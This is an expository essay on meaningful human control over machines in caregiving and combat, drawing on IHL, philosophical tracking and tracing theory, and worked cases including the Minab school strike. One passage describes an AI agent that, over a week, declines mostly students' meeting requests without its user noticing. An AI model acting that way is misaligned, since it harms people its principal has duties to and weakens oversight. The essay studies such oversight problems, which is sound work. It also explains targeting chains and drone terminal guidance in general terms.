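# Human control over machine decisions in caregiving and combat

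## Two settings where decisions pass to machines

Software and robots now take part in decisions about who receives care, how dependent people live from day to day, and whom soldiers attack. Human control over such a decision means that people keep enough knowledge, time, authority and responsibility for it to count as theirs. Writers on robotics have discussed care and combat together for years. An early example, Noel Sharkey's two-page *Science* article *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (2008), named two main areas of ethical risk in the spread of service robots (robots that work outside factories): the care of children and elderly people, and autonomous weapons.

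Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, was writing about products that already existed. Japanese and South Korean companies had developed child-minding robots that could hold a conversation, recognise faces and raise an alert when a child moved out of range. Products for elderly people included a feeding robot, a bathtub that washed and rinsed its occupant, and a household robot that gave reminders about medicine. Coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had deployed more than 5,000 mobile robots, most of them for surveillance or bomb disposal and some of them armed. A person still decided when an armed robot used lethal force. But the US armed services had given high priority to robots that could find and destroy targets on their own, partly because a single soldier cannot steer several machines at once. Sharkey found no law or policy guidance on robot child care apart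 from negligence law, which no court had yet applied to a robot minder.

He described the military questions as separate from those about care, and his article connected the two mainly by observing that the machines were arriving faster than the rules. A better reason to compare them is that in both settings a machine acts on people who may be unable to resist it, in place of a person who was expected to exercise judgement. A small child cannot dismiss a robot minder, and a wounded soldier cannot explain himself to a heat sensor. Families expect a nurse to notice when a case is unusual, and a soldier is expected to do so under the law.

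In *A Literature Review on New Robotics*, Royakkers and van Est (2015) covered a wider range of settings, including the home, health care, traffic, the police and the army, and asked how far society wants to go in automating care or killing. But a care robot, unlike a weapon, is supposed to benefit the person it acts on, and that person can often object. An agency can also restore care hours that it wrongly cut, though not the months lived without them, while nobody can undo a strike. The comparison between care and combat therefore works better for the people in charge of the machines than for the people the machines act on.

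### Two meanings of autonomy, and who can lose control

The word "autonomy" has two senses in this field. Personal autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by their own reasons. Machine autonomy is a system's ability to carry out a task, once started, without further human action. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defines machine autonomy similarly and treats it as a matter of degree. A drone that flies back to base after a malfunction is at the low end.

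Sharkey distinguishes automatic machines from autonomous robots. An automatic machine, such as a robot arm that paints cars, runs through a fixed sequence in a structured setting. An autonomous robot works in open, unstructured surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. A program still controls it, so its autonomy does not imply that it has reasons of its own.

The two kinds of autonomy can increase together. A feeding robot may let someone who cannot lift a spoon eat without waiting for an aide, and Sharkey accepted that such machines can help elderly people stay independent at home. One kind can also increase without the other. Sharkey feared that the same people might end up cared for only by machines, and a person in that position has nobody to ask for something the robot cannot do.

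Several people can lose control when a machine takes over part of a decision:

- The person cared for can lose their say over how they live.
- The carer or clinician can lose control of work for which they still answer. Royakkers and van Est found no hard evidence in 2015 that robots would solve staff shortages in health care. They expected tasks and responsibilities to move around instead.
- The operator, who handles or watches a weapon in use, may have only moments in which to step in.
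- The commander, who plans or orders an attack, may have to judge it before anyone knows what the weapon will strike.

The person a weapon strikes is not on this list because they never had control over the decision. Their protection depends entirely on duties that other people carry out.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much a person takes part in the cycle of selecting a target and applying force, which specialists call the loop. In medicine, an appendix to CPT, the set of codes for medical services that the American Medical Association maintains, grades autonomous medical software in three levels. The association does not use the term "loop", but its levels fit the Human Rights Watch scheme fairly well.

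With a **human in the loop**, the machine acts only on a human command. In 2012, the armed drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan helped to identify targets, and a person decided whether to fire. The equivalent in care is Level I in the American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*. The software draws a conclusion and offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a physician or other qualified professional must act before anything happens to the patient.

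**Human on the loop.** The machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy first installed on a ship in 1980, detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. Navies generally run such systems under an operator who can cancel or suspend an attack. In care, Level III software in the American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* starts to manage the patient's condition automatically and continues unless a professional intervenes. Level II software also puts a human on the loop, but it must provide a reasonable opportunity, such as an alert, to stop an action before it begins, which is much more valuable than being able to interrupt the action later.

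**Human out of the loop.** The machine selects and acts with no human input after activation. A landmine is the simplest military example, since the presence or contact of a person or vehicle sets it off. (Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but it was referring to more capable robots.) Care has no equally settled example. The closest is Sharkey's worry that parents might leave a child with a robot minder for many hours or even days. The robots he described let a parent watch and speak through them from a distance. A parent who does this is on the loop, so the example applies only when nobody is watching.

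As the robot minder shows, the labels describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself. South Korea installed the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot, for testing along the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. It needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement was in use. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, noted in its report on the Geneva arms talks of November 2026 that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

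Official terms do not match the scheme exactly either. Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its categories with those in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive uses "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons with no human involvement after activation and for those with a human supervisor, so an American "autonomous" weapon may well have someone on the loop. Human Rights Watch counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter.

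Having a human in the loop also does not guarantee much control. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends a recommended response to an operator, who gives the command to fire. The operator is in the loop but has to decide almost instantly for the interception to work. Theories of meaningful human control are attempts to specify what else a person needs to be in control.

### Autonomous weapon systems, decision-support systems and care robots

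An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without intervention by a human operator. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that most definitions are based on this capacity, including those of the US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war.

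The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The system compares the readings with a target profile, a general description of a type of target, for example a certain model of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike, so the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

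Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapon systems, along with ship-defence guns like the Phalanx and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Its definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already chosen. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor. The ICRC is concerned that militaries are now loosening these limits.

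The line between a person selecting a target and a machine selecting it can be fine. A commander who sends a weapon against a particular enemy formation has selected the target, but if the commander specifies only a class of vehicle and the weapon finds the individual vehicles, the machine has made the selection. In a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks on these weapons says that a system that picks its targets from within a class set by people still counts as autonomous.

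A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or scores options while a person formally decides. Armies use such systems to assess intelligence and propose targets. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists them separately from autonomous weapon systems. According to Sari, the legal reason for this separation is that an autonomous weapon system applies force itself, so the rules on weapons govern it, while a decision-support system only informs someone else's decision to use force. One attack may involve both, with software at headquarters helping to choose the kind of target and a weapon in the field finding a target of that kind.

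Hospitals, insurers and public agencies also use decision-support systems. Care and combat are most alike in their use of these systems, because in both a person receives a score or a recommendation and has to decide what to do about it. The medical association's Level I software is of this kind, but its Level III software is not, because it acts without waiting for anyone's decision.

A care robot is a physical machine that assists, monitors or keeps company with a person who needs care. Royakkers and van Est describe RIBA II, a Japanese robot that helps human carers to lift people, and Kompai, a wheeled robot without arms that responds to spoken commands and connects a person at home to a doctor by video. Paro, a soft robotic seal, provides company. These machines differ a good deal in what they take over. RIBA II works with a carer in the room, while Kompai is meant to let someone live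 at home for longer without a carer.

### The rules each setting starts from

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles come up throughout the debate on autonomous weapon systems.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he steals them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is doing it to help the enemy. A camera could record the same movements in both cases.

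Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The principle allows some civilian harm, and there is no fixed formula for weighing that harm against the advantage. The attackers must make the judgement before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee.

As precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs.

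The ICRC holds that humans must make these legal judgements and cannot delegate them to machines. States have moved partway towards that view. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), government experts adopted a report that September affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

In care, the corresponding basis is informed consent. Before treatment, a clinician explains the proposal, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. A person who can understand and weigh this information then agrees or refuses without pressure, and can change their mind later. This is meant to protect personal autonomy, so a competent adult may refuse even treatment that would clearly help.

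International humanitarian law (IHL) and informed consent are only partly alike. IHL places duties on the attacker and does not require the agreement of the person under attack, whereas informed consent lets the person affected agree or refuse. But machines make both harder to uphold for a similar reason. The ICRC argues that a commander who cannot understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do is in effect firing blind. Similarly, a clinician who cannot explain what a system will do is poorly placed to obtain informed consent to its use.

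A young child or a person with advanced dementia cannot consent to a care robot, so a parent, relative or legal representative has to decide for them. Many of the people Sharkey was worried about depend on someone else's consent in this way.

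## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British government policy. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons control, had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots the year before. *Killer Robots* made the ban part of a broader demand that international law require states to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control.

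Others soon used the phrase more loosely. UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted in 2014 that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". A speaker might then mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets) or over each attack. Human Rights Watch (2016) wanted humans to control the critical functions in each attack, and did not think control over a whole operation was enough. The difference matters because a general can control an operation without knowing what a particular weapon is about to hit. Writing for Article 36, Moyes (2016) acknowledged in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that governments, organisations and individual writers had adapted the phrase to their own purposes.

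### What the person in control needs

The word "meaningful" is less important than the cases it rules out. The US Defense Department's directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Article 36 has accepted that such wordings can mean much the same as "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for an American think tank, describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. Each time, a human fires a weapon without knowing at what or why.

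Moyes and Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), start from the same case. They add that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, so the standard has to require more control than the button-presser has. The table compares the standards that four groups set. One of them, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), is an expert group that includes Article 36's staff.

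| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Roff and Moyes, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects | Full awareness of the target area, and the ability to notice and react to changes | Enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that the action is lawful | Accurate knowledge of the outcome sought, the technology and the context |
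| Decision | A positive action by an operator starts the attack | Active thought about the attack, with time to deliberate | An informed, conscious decision to use the weapon | Human action while the information is still relevant |
| Stopping the attack | Not listed | A means to suspend or abort it rapidly | Not required | Potential for timely intervention |
| Technology and training | Not listed | Not listed | Proper design and testing, and trained operators | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology |
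| Accountability | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome | Not listed | Follows from an informed decision | Identifiable people answer to a certain standard |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether meaningful control requires the ability to stop an attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that nobody could call back a stone from a sling, and that armies have fired without a full view of the target area since at least the catapult. They argue that a definition almost no past weapon could meet does little to show what is new about autonomy. They focus instead on what the person knew when deciding. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. In their view, the pilot still has meaningful control because he understands how the missile behaves and judges whether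 the shot is lawful.

Checking a definition against accepted weapons is sensible, but it assumes that present practice is good enough. Horowitz and Scharre's own example of a possible accountability gap involves a weapon already in service. In 2003, during the Iraq War, a US Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

Roff and Moyes are stricter about who must exercise control. The Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. Roff and Moyes infer that people must make the legal judgement attack by attack, at the tactical level, and that an order from a higher headquarters cannot replace it. A weapon therefore may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. But the law does not define how large an attack can be. One attack may include several strikes on several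 objects, and if a weapon's search for a class of vehicle across a whole region counted as one attack, a single decision could cover weeks of fighting. Roff and Moyes want to require human control partly to prevent this.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derive what human control should involve from the objections to autonomous weapons. Critics say that such weapons could not comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, that they would leave nobody accountable, and that they would violate human dignity. On this approach, control is meaningful when it resolves these objections. This is a reason to vary the amount of control with the weapon and its use. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles raises little concern about dignity, while a weapon that searches a town for people is open to all three objections. Requiring the same control over both would be too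 strict for the gun or too lax for the other weapon.

### Control as a condition of responsibility

Lists like these do not explain why their elements belong together. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply the missing theory. They begin with the older question of what kind of control a person must have over an ordinary action to be morally responsible for it.

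The theory is based on compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have ordinary causes. Someone who believes that responsibility depends on a special human power outside the chain of causes may conclude that no human is responsible for a decision handed to a machine. A compatibilist can instead examine the process that led to the action, and that process may include a machine.

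Their model is the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. A person has guidance control over an action when the process behind it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances a strong reason against the action would lead the person not to do it.

An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger on the street may recognise every reason to go out and help, yet stay indoors because his phobia stops his behaviour from responding to those reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but the process behind her decisions is not her own. A process can be a person's own without being a good one. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because he chose to rely on chance.

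Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. They turn responsiveness to reasons into a tracking condition and ownership into a tracing condition, and regard both as necessary for meaningful human control.

### Tracking

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. The two philosophers explain "respond" using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true and well-supported belief may still not be knowledge if the person would have held it even if it were false. Suppose you watch a tennis final, leave the room at match point and come back to see your player win. Rain has interrupted play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final between the same players. Your player later wins this year's match too. Your belief that he wins this year's final is true,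 but you would have held it even if he had lost.

The same test applies to a weapon's sensors. Let P stand for "children are present at the target". A system tracks P if two conditional statements hold:

- If P were true and the commander relied on the system, it would report that children are present.
- If P were false and the commander relied on the system, it would not report that children are present.

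These statements concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record in one setting does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not rule out systems that work with probabilities, but someone then has to decide how reliable such a system must be for its purpose.

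The condition requires the system to track both the facts and the moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. A weapon that detected children perfectly and attacked anyway would track the fact that they were there, but not the commander's reason to hold fire.

The theory requires a system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. A self-driving car can be under meaningful human control even when it does not respond to its driver's wish to speed, because it tracks the reasons of the legislators who wrote the traffic rules. Meaningful human control also does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack because that suits her. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions, since it does what she wants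 and she is clearly culpable.

A system can also meet the tracking condition without becoming more sophisticated. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if planners give it a separate lane.

### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. If someone secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility traces back to that person and the driver is not to blame.

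Responsibility for what a complex machine does usually involves several people. Modern aircraft have collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in an emergency but can override. A pilot ought to check before take-off that the system will allow any action he may have to take. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics when he makes that check, and if one of them has failed in a duty, that person may be responsible. Designers also have a duty to make the pilot's check possible.

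Tracing requires at least one person in this chain to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that commanders answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control. The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for the harm the weapon causes.

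This condition is more demanding than naming a responsible officer, because a signature on a form shows who is formally in charge but not whether that person understood the machine.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer cannot build "responsiveness to relevant moral reasons" directly, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues translated the two conditions into four properties in *Meaningful human control* (2021). The group, mostly based at Delft, included engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers. They treated the people and the machine as one system.

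1. The system has an explicit domain of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the machine stays within it.
2. The people and the machine have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, so that they do not work from conflicting pictures of the situation.
3. A person's responsibility is commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the machine's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

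The idea of a domain comes from automated driving, where engineers specify the roads, weather and traffic that a car can handle and leave everything else to the driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral boundary to this technical one. A machine may be able to handle some situations in which nobody should use it, just as people can use a hammer as a weapon but ought not to.

One of their two test cases is a car that can complete most trips by itself. The manufacturer advertises this but requires the driver to stay alert throughout and take over on request, although the car does not monitor whether the driver is paying attention. This fits poorly with the third property, because the driver has a responsibility that the product makes hard to fulfil. In the other case, software scores job applicants from their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice in a video interview.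 The employer has plenty of authority, because it sets the pass mark, but little understanding of the scores, because it gets no explanation of them.

The properties are easier to inspect than the conditions behind them, but someone still has to make the moral decisions about which situations belong in the domain and whose reasons the system should follow. Researchers have applied the Delft theory's central concept to surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and weapons, and the answers differ between these settings.

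### A refused dose and an attempted surrender

In a hypothetical case, an elderly man lives alone with a medication robot, which brings him a tablet for high blood pressure every evening on a schedule his doctor set. One evening he refuses it. He understands what the tablet is for, but it makes him dizzy and he has fallen twice.

We can test for tracking by varying only the reason the tablet stays on the tray. If he has forgotten it, a reminder helps. If he is suddenly confused, a person should come and see him. If he has decided not to take it, further reminders become pressure. A robot that detects only whether the tablet is gone will do the same thing in all three cases. Like the classifier that relied on snow, it responds to something that usually accompanies the relevant fact.

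Under the principle of informed consent, the patient decides whether he takes the tablet. The doctor's reasons matter for what she recommends, but they do not override his answer. The definition of tracking does not include this limit. A doctor's reasons are human and moral, so the robot's defenders could argue that it tracks them perfectly well when it keeps trying to give the man the tablet she wants him to take.

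The robot should therefore stop offering the tablet and record a refusal, not a missed dose. It should also offer him a conversation with a clinician, who can explain the risk of stopping and perhaps suggest another drug. If there is real doubt about his ability to decide, the robot should call a person to make that judgement. This fits what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say about service robots, that one in health care should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

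The tracing condition directs attention to the people who installed the robot. Perhaps the nurse assumes that the software can recognise a refusal, while the engineers assume that a nurse reads the log every day. Each assumption is sensible, but no one both understands the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for them. The provider could fix this by training the nurse, telling her plainly what the robot cannot detect and giving her time to follow up refusals.

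Suppose a commander sends a loitering weapon over an area to find and strike a certain model of armoured vehicle. Before it strikes, the soldiers in one vehicle stop, open the hatch and wave a white cloth. Their surrender protects them under international humanitarian law, but the weapon's target profile consists of shape and heat, which the cloth does not change.

The conditional test is useful here too, because it shows that the weapon would strike whether the crew were fighting or surrendering. It fails to track a fact on which the lawfulness of the attack depends, and so fails to track any reason the commander has to spare people who give up. A live video link would help if an operator had the time, training and authority to call off the strike. The commander could also restrict the weapon to targets that cannot surrender, such as incoming missiles, much as planners give the limited car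 its own lane.

Tracing requires the commander to know that the weapon cannot recognise a surrender and to understand that she will answer for the consequences. If she knows this and sends the weapon where soldiers are likely to surrender, she is clearly responsible. If the manufacturer told her that the weapon "distinguishes combatants" and she could not check, the manufacturer or the officials who approved the purchase may be responsible instead.

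Neither machine can detect a signal that should change its behaviour, but the two signals have different kinds of authority. The patient's refusal is decisive because the treatment is his to accept or reject. The soldier's consent has no such role, and wishing to live does not protect a soldier who keeps fighting. Surrender counts because the law imposes a duty on the attacker when a soldier surrenders.

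Surrender resembles refusal in that a person's choice changes what others may do to them. But a soldier must stop fighting to be protected, while a patient can refuse without offering anything in return. The controls must also differ, because engineers can give a patient a button that stops the robot, but an enemy given a button that stops the weapon would press it and go on fighting. People on the attacking side must therefore control the weapon and look for signs of surrender.

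### Whether the phrase is too vague

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude", or lead to bad policy if states wrote it into an agreement but interpreted it differently. A decade later, Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025) still found no universally accepted definition. It reports broad agreement on the ideal but serious disagreement about how to put it into practice.

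Roff and Moyes reply that critics misread the word "meaningful". They say it marks a standard that states have yet to set, and that setting it is a political choice that a technical definition cannot replace. They also doubt that a promise only to obey existing law is any clearer, because a government can still interpret "attack" so broadly that one human judgement covers many strikes.

This answers part of the objection. Law often relies on open terms such as proportionality, which has no fixed formula. The phrase also excludes some arrangements on any reading, such as a person pressing a button when a light comes on. In harder cases, such as an operator with ten seconds to decide and a fairly reliable screen, the Delft theory only shifts the vagueness to the words "relevant" and "sufficient". That is still an improvement, because people can then debate whose reasons a system should follow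 and how reliably, and can test part of the answer.

### Fast machines and orders given in advance

A different criticism is that people cannot control machines that act faster than they can think. Devitt (2023) writes in *Meaningful Human Command* that if war keeps getting faster while human cognition stays the same, people seem bound to lose awareness and understanding, and with them responsibility. Training can speed up a soldier's reactions, up to a point, but not careful deliberation. Slow machines are also hard to control, because someone supervising a vessel that monitors an empty ocean for months will stop paying attention. A swarm may present too many simultaneous decisions for anyone to follow.

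Roff and Moyes allow that "timely" intervention may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system may intervene where a human would be too slow. This automatic cut-out can make a weapon safer, but it involves no human judgement at the moment of the strike, so any human judgement has to come earlier.

Specialists disagree about whether a judgement made before deployment is enough for human control. Asaro, among others, holds that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it begins. The legal scholar Mark Roorda holds that a weapon can remain under control without anyone involved at that stage, provided that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deployed it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that present procedures give commanders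 the necessary understanding. Ordering a general to assess such a weapon before using it does not make the general able to do so. The assessment would have to cover the weapon's range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for extra supervision, whether it can be switched off at once, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators.

Devitt proposes that commanders prepare by writing an "advance control directive" that sets out what an autonomous system may and may not do while it is out of reach. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they later became unable to decide. To learn what they were authorising, commanders would first work through the system's behaviour in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow them. Devitt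 offers this as a method to develop and does not claim that it already secures responsibility.

Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have had some success, for example with dementia patients, but that much evidence shows they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illness takes unexpected turns, and it is very hard to have a conversation deep enough to cover them. War is similarly unpredictable. Devitt responds that, unlike a patient, a machine can be restricted to the functions for which planning works and will not change its mind.

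The refused dose and the attempted surrender illustrate how the two kinds of directive differ. A patient's directive has authority because it concerns the patient's own body. A commander's directive concerns other people, who had no part in writing it and whose situation may change after she signs. It can show what she intended and make her easier to hold to account, but it cannot make an attack lawful if the crew has since surrendered. Advance orders are most convincing for a single attack in a small area over a short time, where the facts she relied on are unlikely to change. They become weaker as the area and the period grow, which is also why Roff and Moyes tie control to the individual attack.

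### Good reasons or the user's own

The commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack is an awkward case for the Delft theory. It seems strange to say that her weapon successfully tracked reasons merely because it served her purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system under meaningful control must track normative reasons. These count for or against an action whether or not anyone cares about them, unlike motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person takes themselves to be acting on. On this view, serving the commander's wish for an advantage would not be enough for meaningful control.

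Veluwenkamp himself recognises a problem with this change. If a good reason is a reason for everybody, a system that follows it is not following anyone in particular. Tracking then no longer shows who controls the system, although the theory was meant to establish who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues base their answer on the idea of a role. They write about AI agents, software that plans and carries out long series of actions, and their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The agent declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The leader may never have told the agent that students matter, and she may not have been thinking about them. Even so, her role as their supervisor gives her a normative reason of her own to make time for them.

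They think she should write such commitments into the agent's instructions beforehand, inspect the pattern of its actions afterwards, and revise the instructions. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while checking the totals only occasionally might reveal the harm too late.

In the two worked examples, a nurse's role gives her a reason to respect a competent patient's refusal of a tablet, even if she would much prefer the patient to take it, and a commander's role gives her a reason to spare soldiers who surrender, whatever she feels about them. A robot or weapon that did not respond to these reasons would not be tracking the reasons of the person in charge, even if it did exactly what that person wanted at the time.

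Baum and colleagues accept that their answer applies only when someone occupies a suitable role. A hospital or an army can usually specify one. A daughter who buys a medication robot for her father also has obligations to him, but she has no professional code that specifies when to stop the reminders.

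## How targets are chosen and where people can intervene

A commander can influence an attack only at the points where she can use her knowledge and authority. US doctrine divides an attack into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Other armed forces divide it differently, but somebody always has to find a possible target, identify it, select it, approve the attack, carry it out and assess the result. Planners may do most of this days ahead, working from lists, or within minutes when a target appears unexpectedly.

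### The sequence in one attack

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but officials who took part in it anonymously described most of the sequence of events to Bloomberg. Their account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). What follows about Minab is their version unless another source is named.

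Finding a target starts with satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and phone locations. Software searches this material for objects or patterns and marks places that may deserve attention. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, uses Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines more than 150 data inputs. People decide where to look and what to look for, but they cannot easily notice what the software misses, because nobody is assigned to examine it. Nobody had to find the Minab site in 2026, because US intelligence had recorded it years earlier as a military compound.

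Identification attaches a description, such as "barracks" or "missile launcher", to what somebody has found. At this stage the software uses old records as well as sensor data to produce a label, sometimes with a confidence score. A person can still ask for a new image, check the label against a separate source or correct the record. At Minab the description was out of date. Walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base, apparently by 2017, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

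Planners choose targets by considering the operation's aims, the possible targets and the available weapons together, and software can turn these into a ranked list. Centcom wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the list-building from hours to several minutes. A planner can remove a target from such a list or hold it back for more checks, but can't tell from the list whether the target's classification is correct.

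A commander usually decides whether to approve a strike, with advice from a lawyer. They work from a file that describes the target, the intended weapon and the expected harm to civilians, which software can help to estimate. The commander can refuse, ask for more evidence, or change the weapon, the aim point or the time. In recent years a specialist team had also routinely checked for civilians around a target, although no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Centcom's team from ten members to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have exposed the error.

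During an engagement, a weapon steers by coordinates, an image or a target profile. An operator can sometimes turn a guided bomb away from its target at the last moment, and newer Tomahawks accept new instructions in flight. Either option requires someone to learn in time that the target is wrong. At Minab, the information had been in the wrong system for seven years.

The final stage, battle damage assessment, has three phases in US practice. Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts completed the first two within a week. These covered basic questions, such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target, and indicated that the United States was responsible. The third phase, in which analysts normally go through all the relevant images and intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official told CNN that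 the internal investigation was meant to replace it, while another source said that both could have gone ahead together. An assessment can correct the records that planners use to choose the next targets. But according to Cohen's sources, Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, even though the war was still going on.

### Weapons that find their own target

The planners of the Minab strike knew which building they were going to hit, although they were wrong about what it was. With an autonomous weapon system, the commander approves an attack on a type of object, within some area and period, before the weapon selects a particular object by comparing its sensor readings with the target profile.

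The software usually calculates a score for how closely the readings resemble the profile, and the weapon strikes if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold catches more of the intended targets, including partly hidden ones, but also more tractors and buses. A high threshold catches fewer of both. Whoever sets the threshold is making a decision about civilian risk, and that person may well be an engineer who will never see where the weapon is used.

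Even a good profile can perform badly in the wrong place. A hypothetical weapon might recognise 90 per cent of tanks and mistake only 2 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 500 other vehicles, it would match 9 tanks and 10 other vehicles, so more than half of its matches would be wrong. If there were only 20 other vehicles, the same software would still match 9 tanks but, on average, less than one other vehicle. A commander's most useful controls over such a weapon are therefore the area, duration and type of target she allows, which she has to set before launch. After launch, she can intervene only if the weapon has a working radio link and she can see what it is about to do.

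In Ukraine the radio link is often the first thing to fail. Both armies use small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video, and both jam the signals. A drone is especially likely to lose contact near the end of its flight, when it drops behind trees or comes close to the enemy's jammers. Developers have responded with terminal guidance, which works roughly as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video and marks the target on the screen.
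2. Software on the drone stores the appearance of the marked object and follows it from one video frame to the next.
3. The drone steers towards the object by itself, whether or not the pilot still has a signal.

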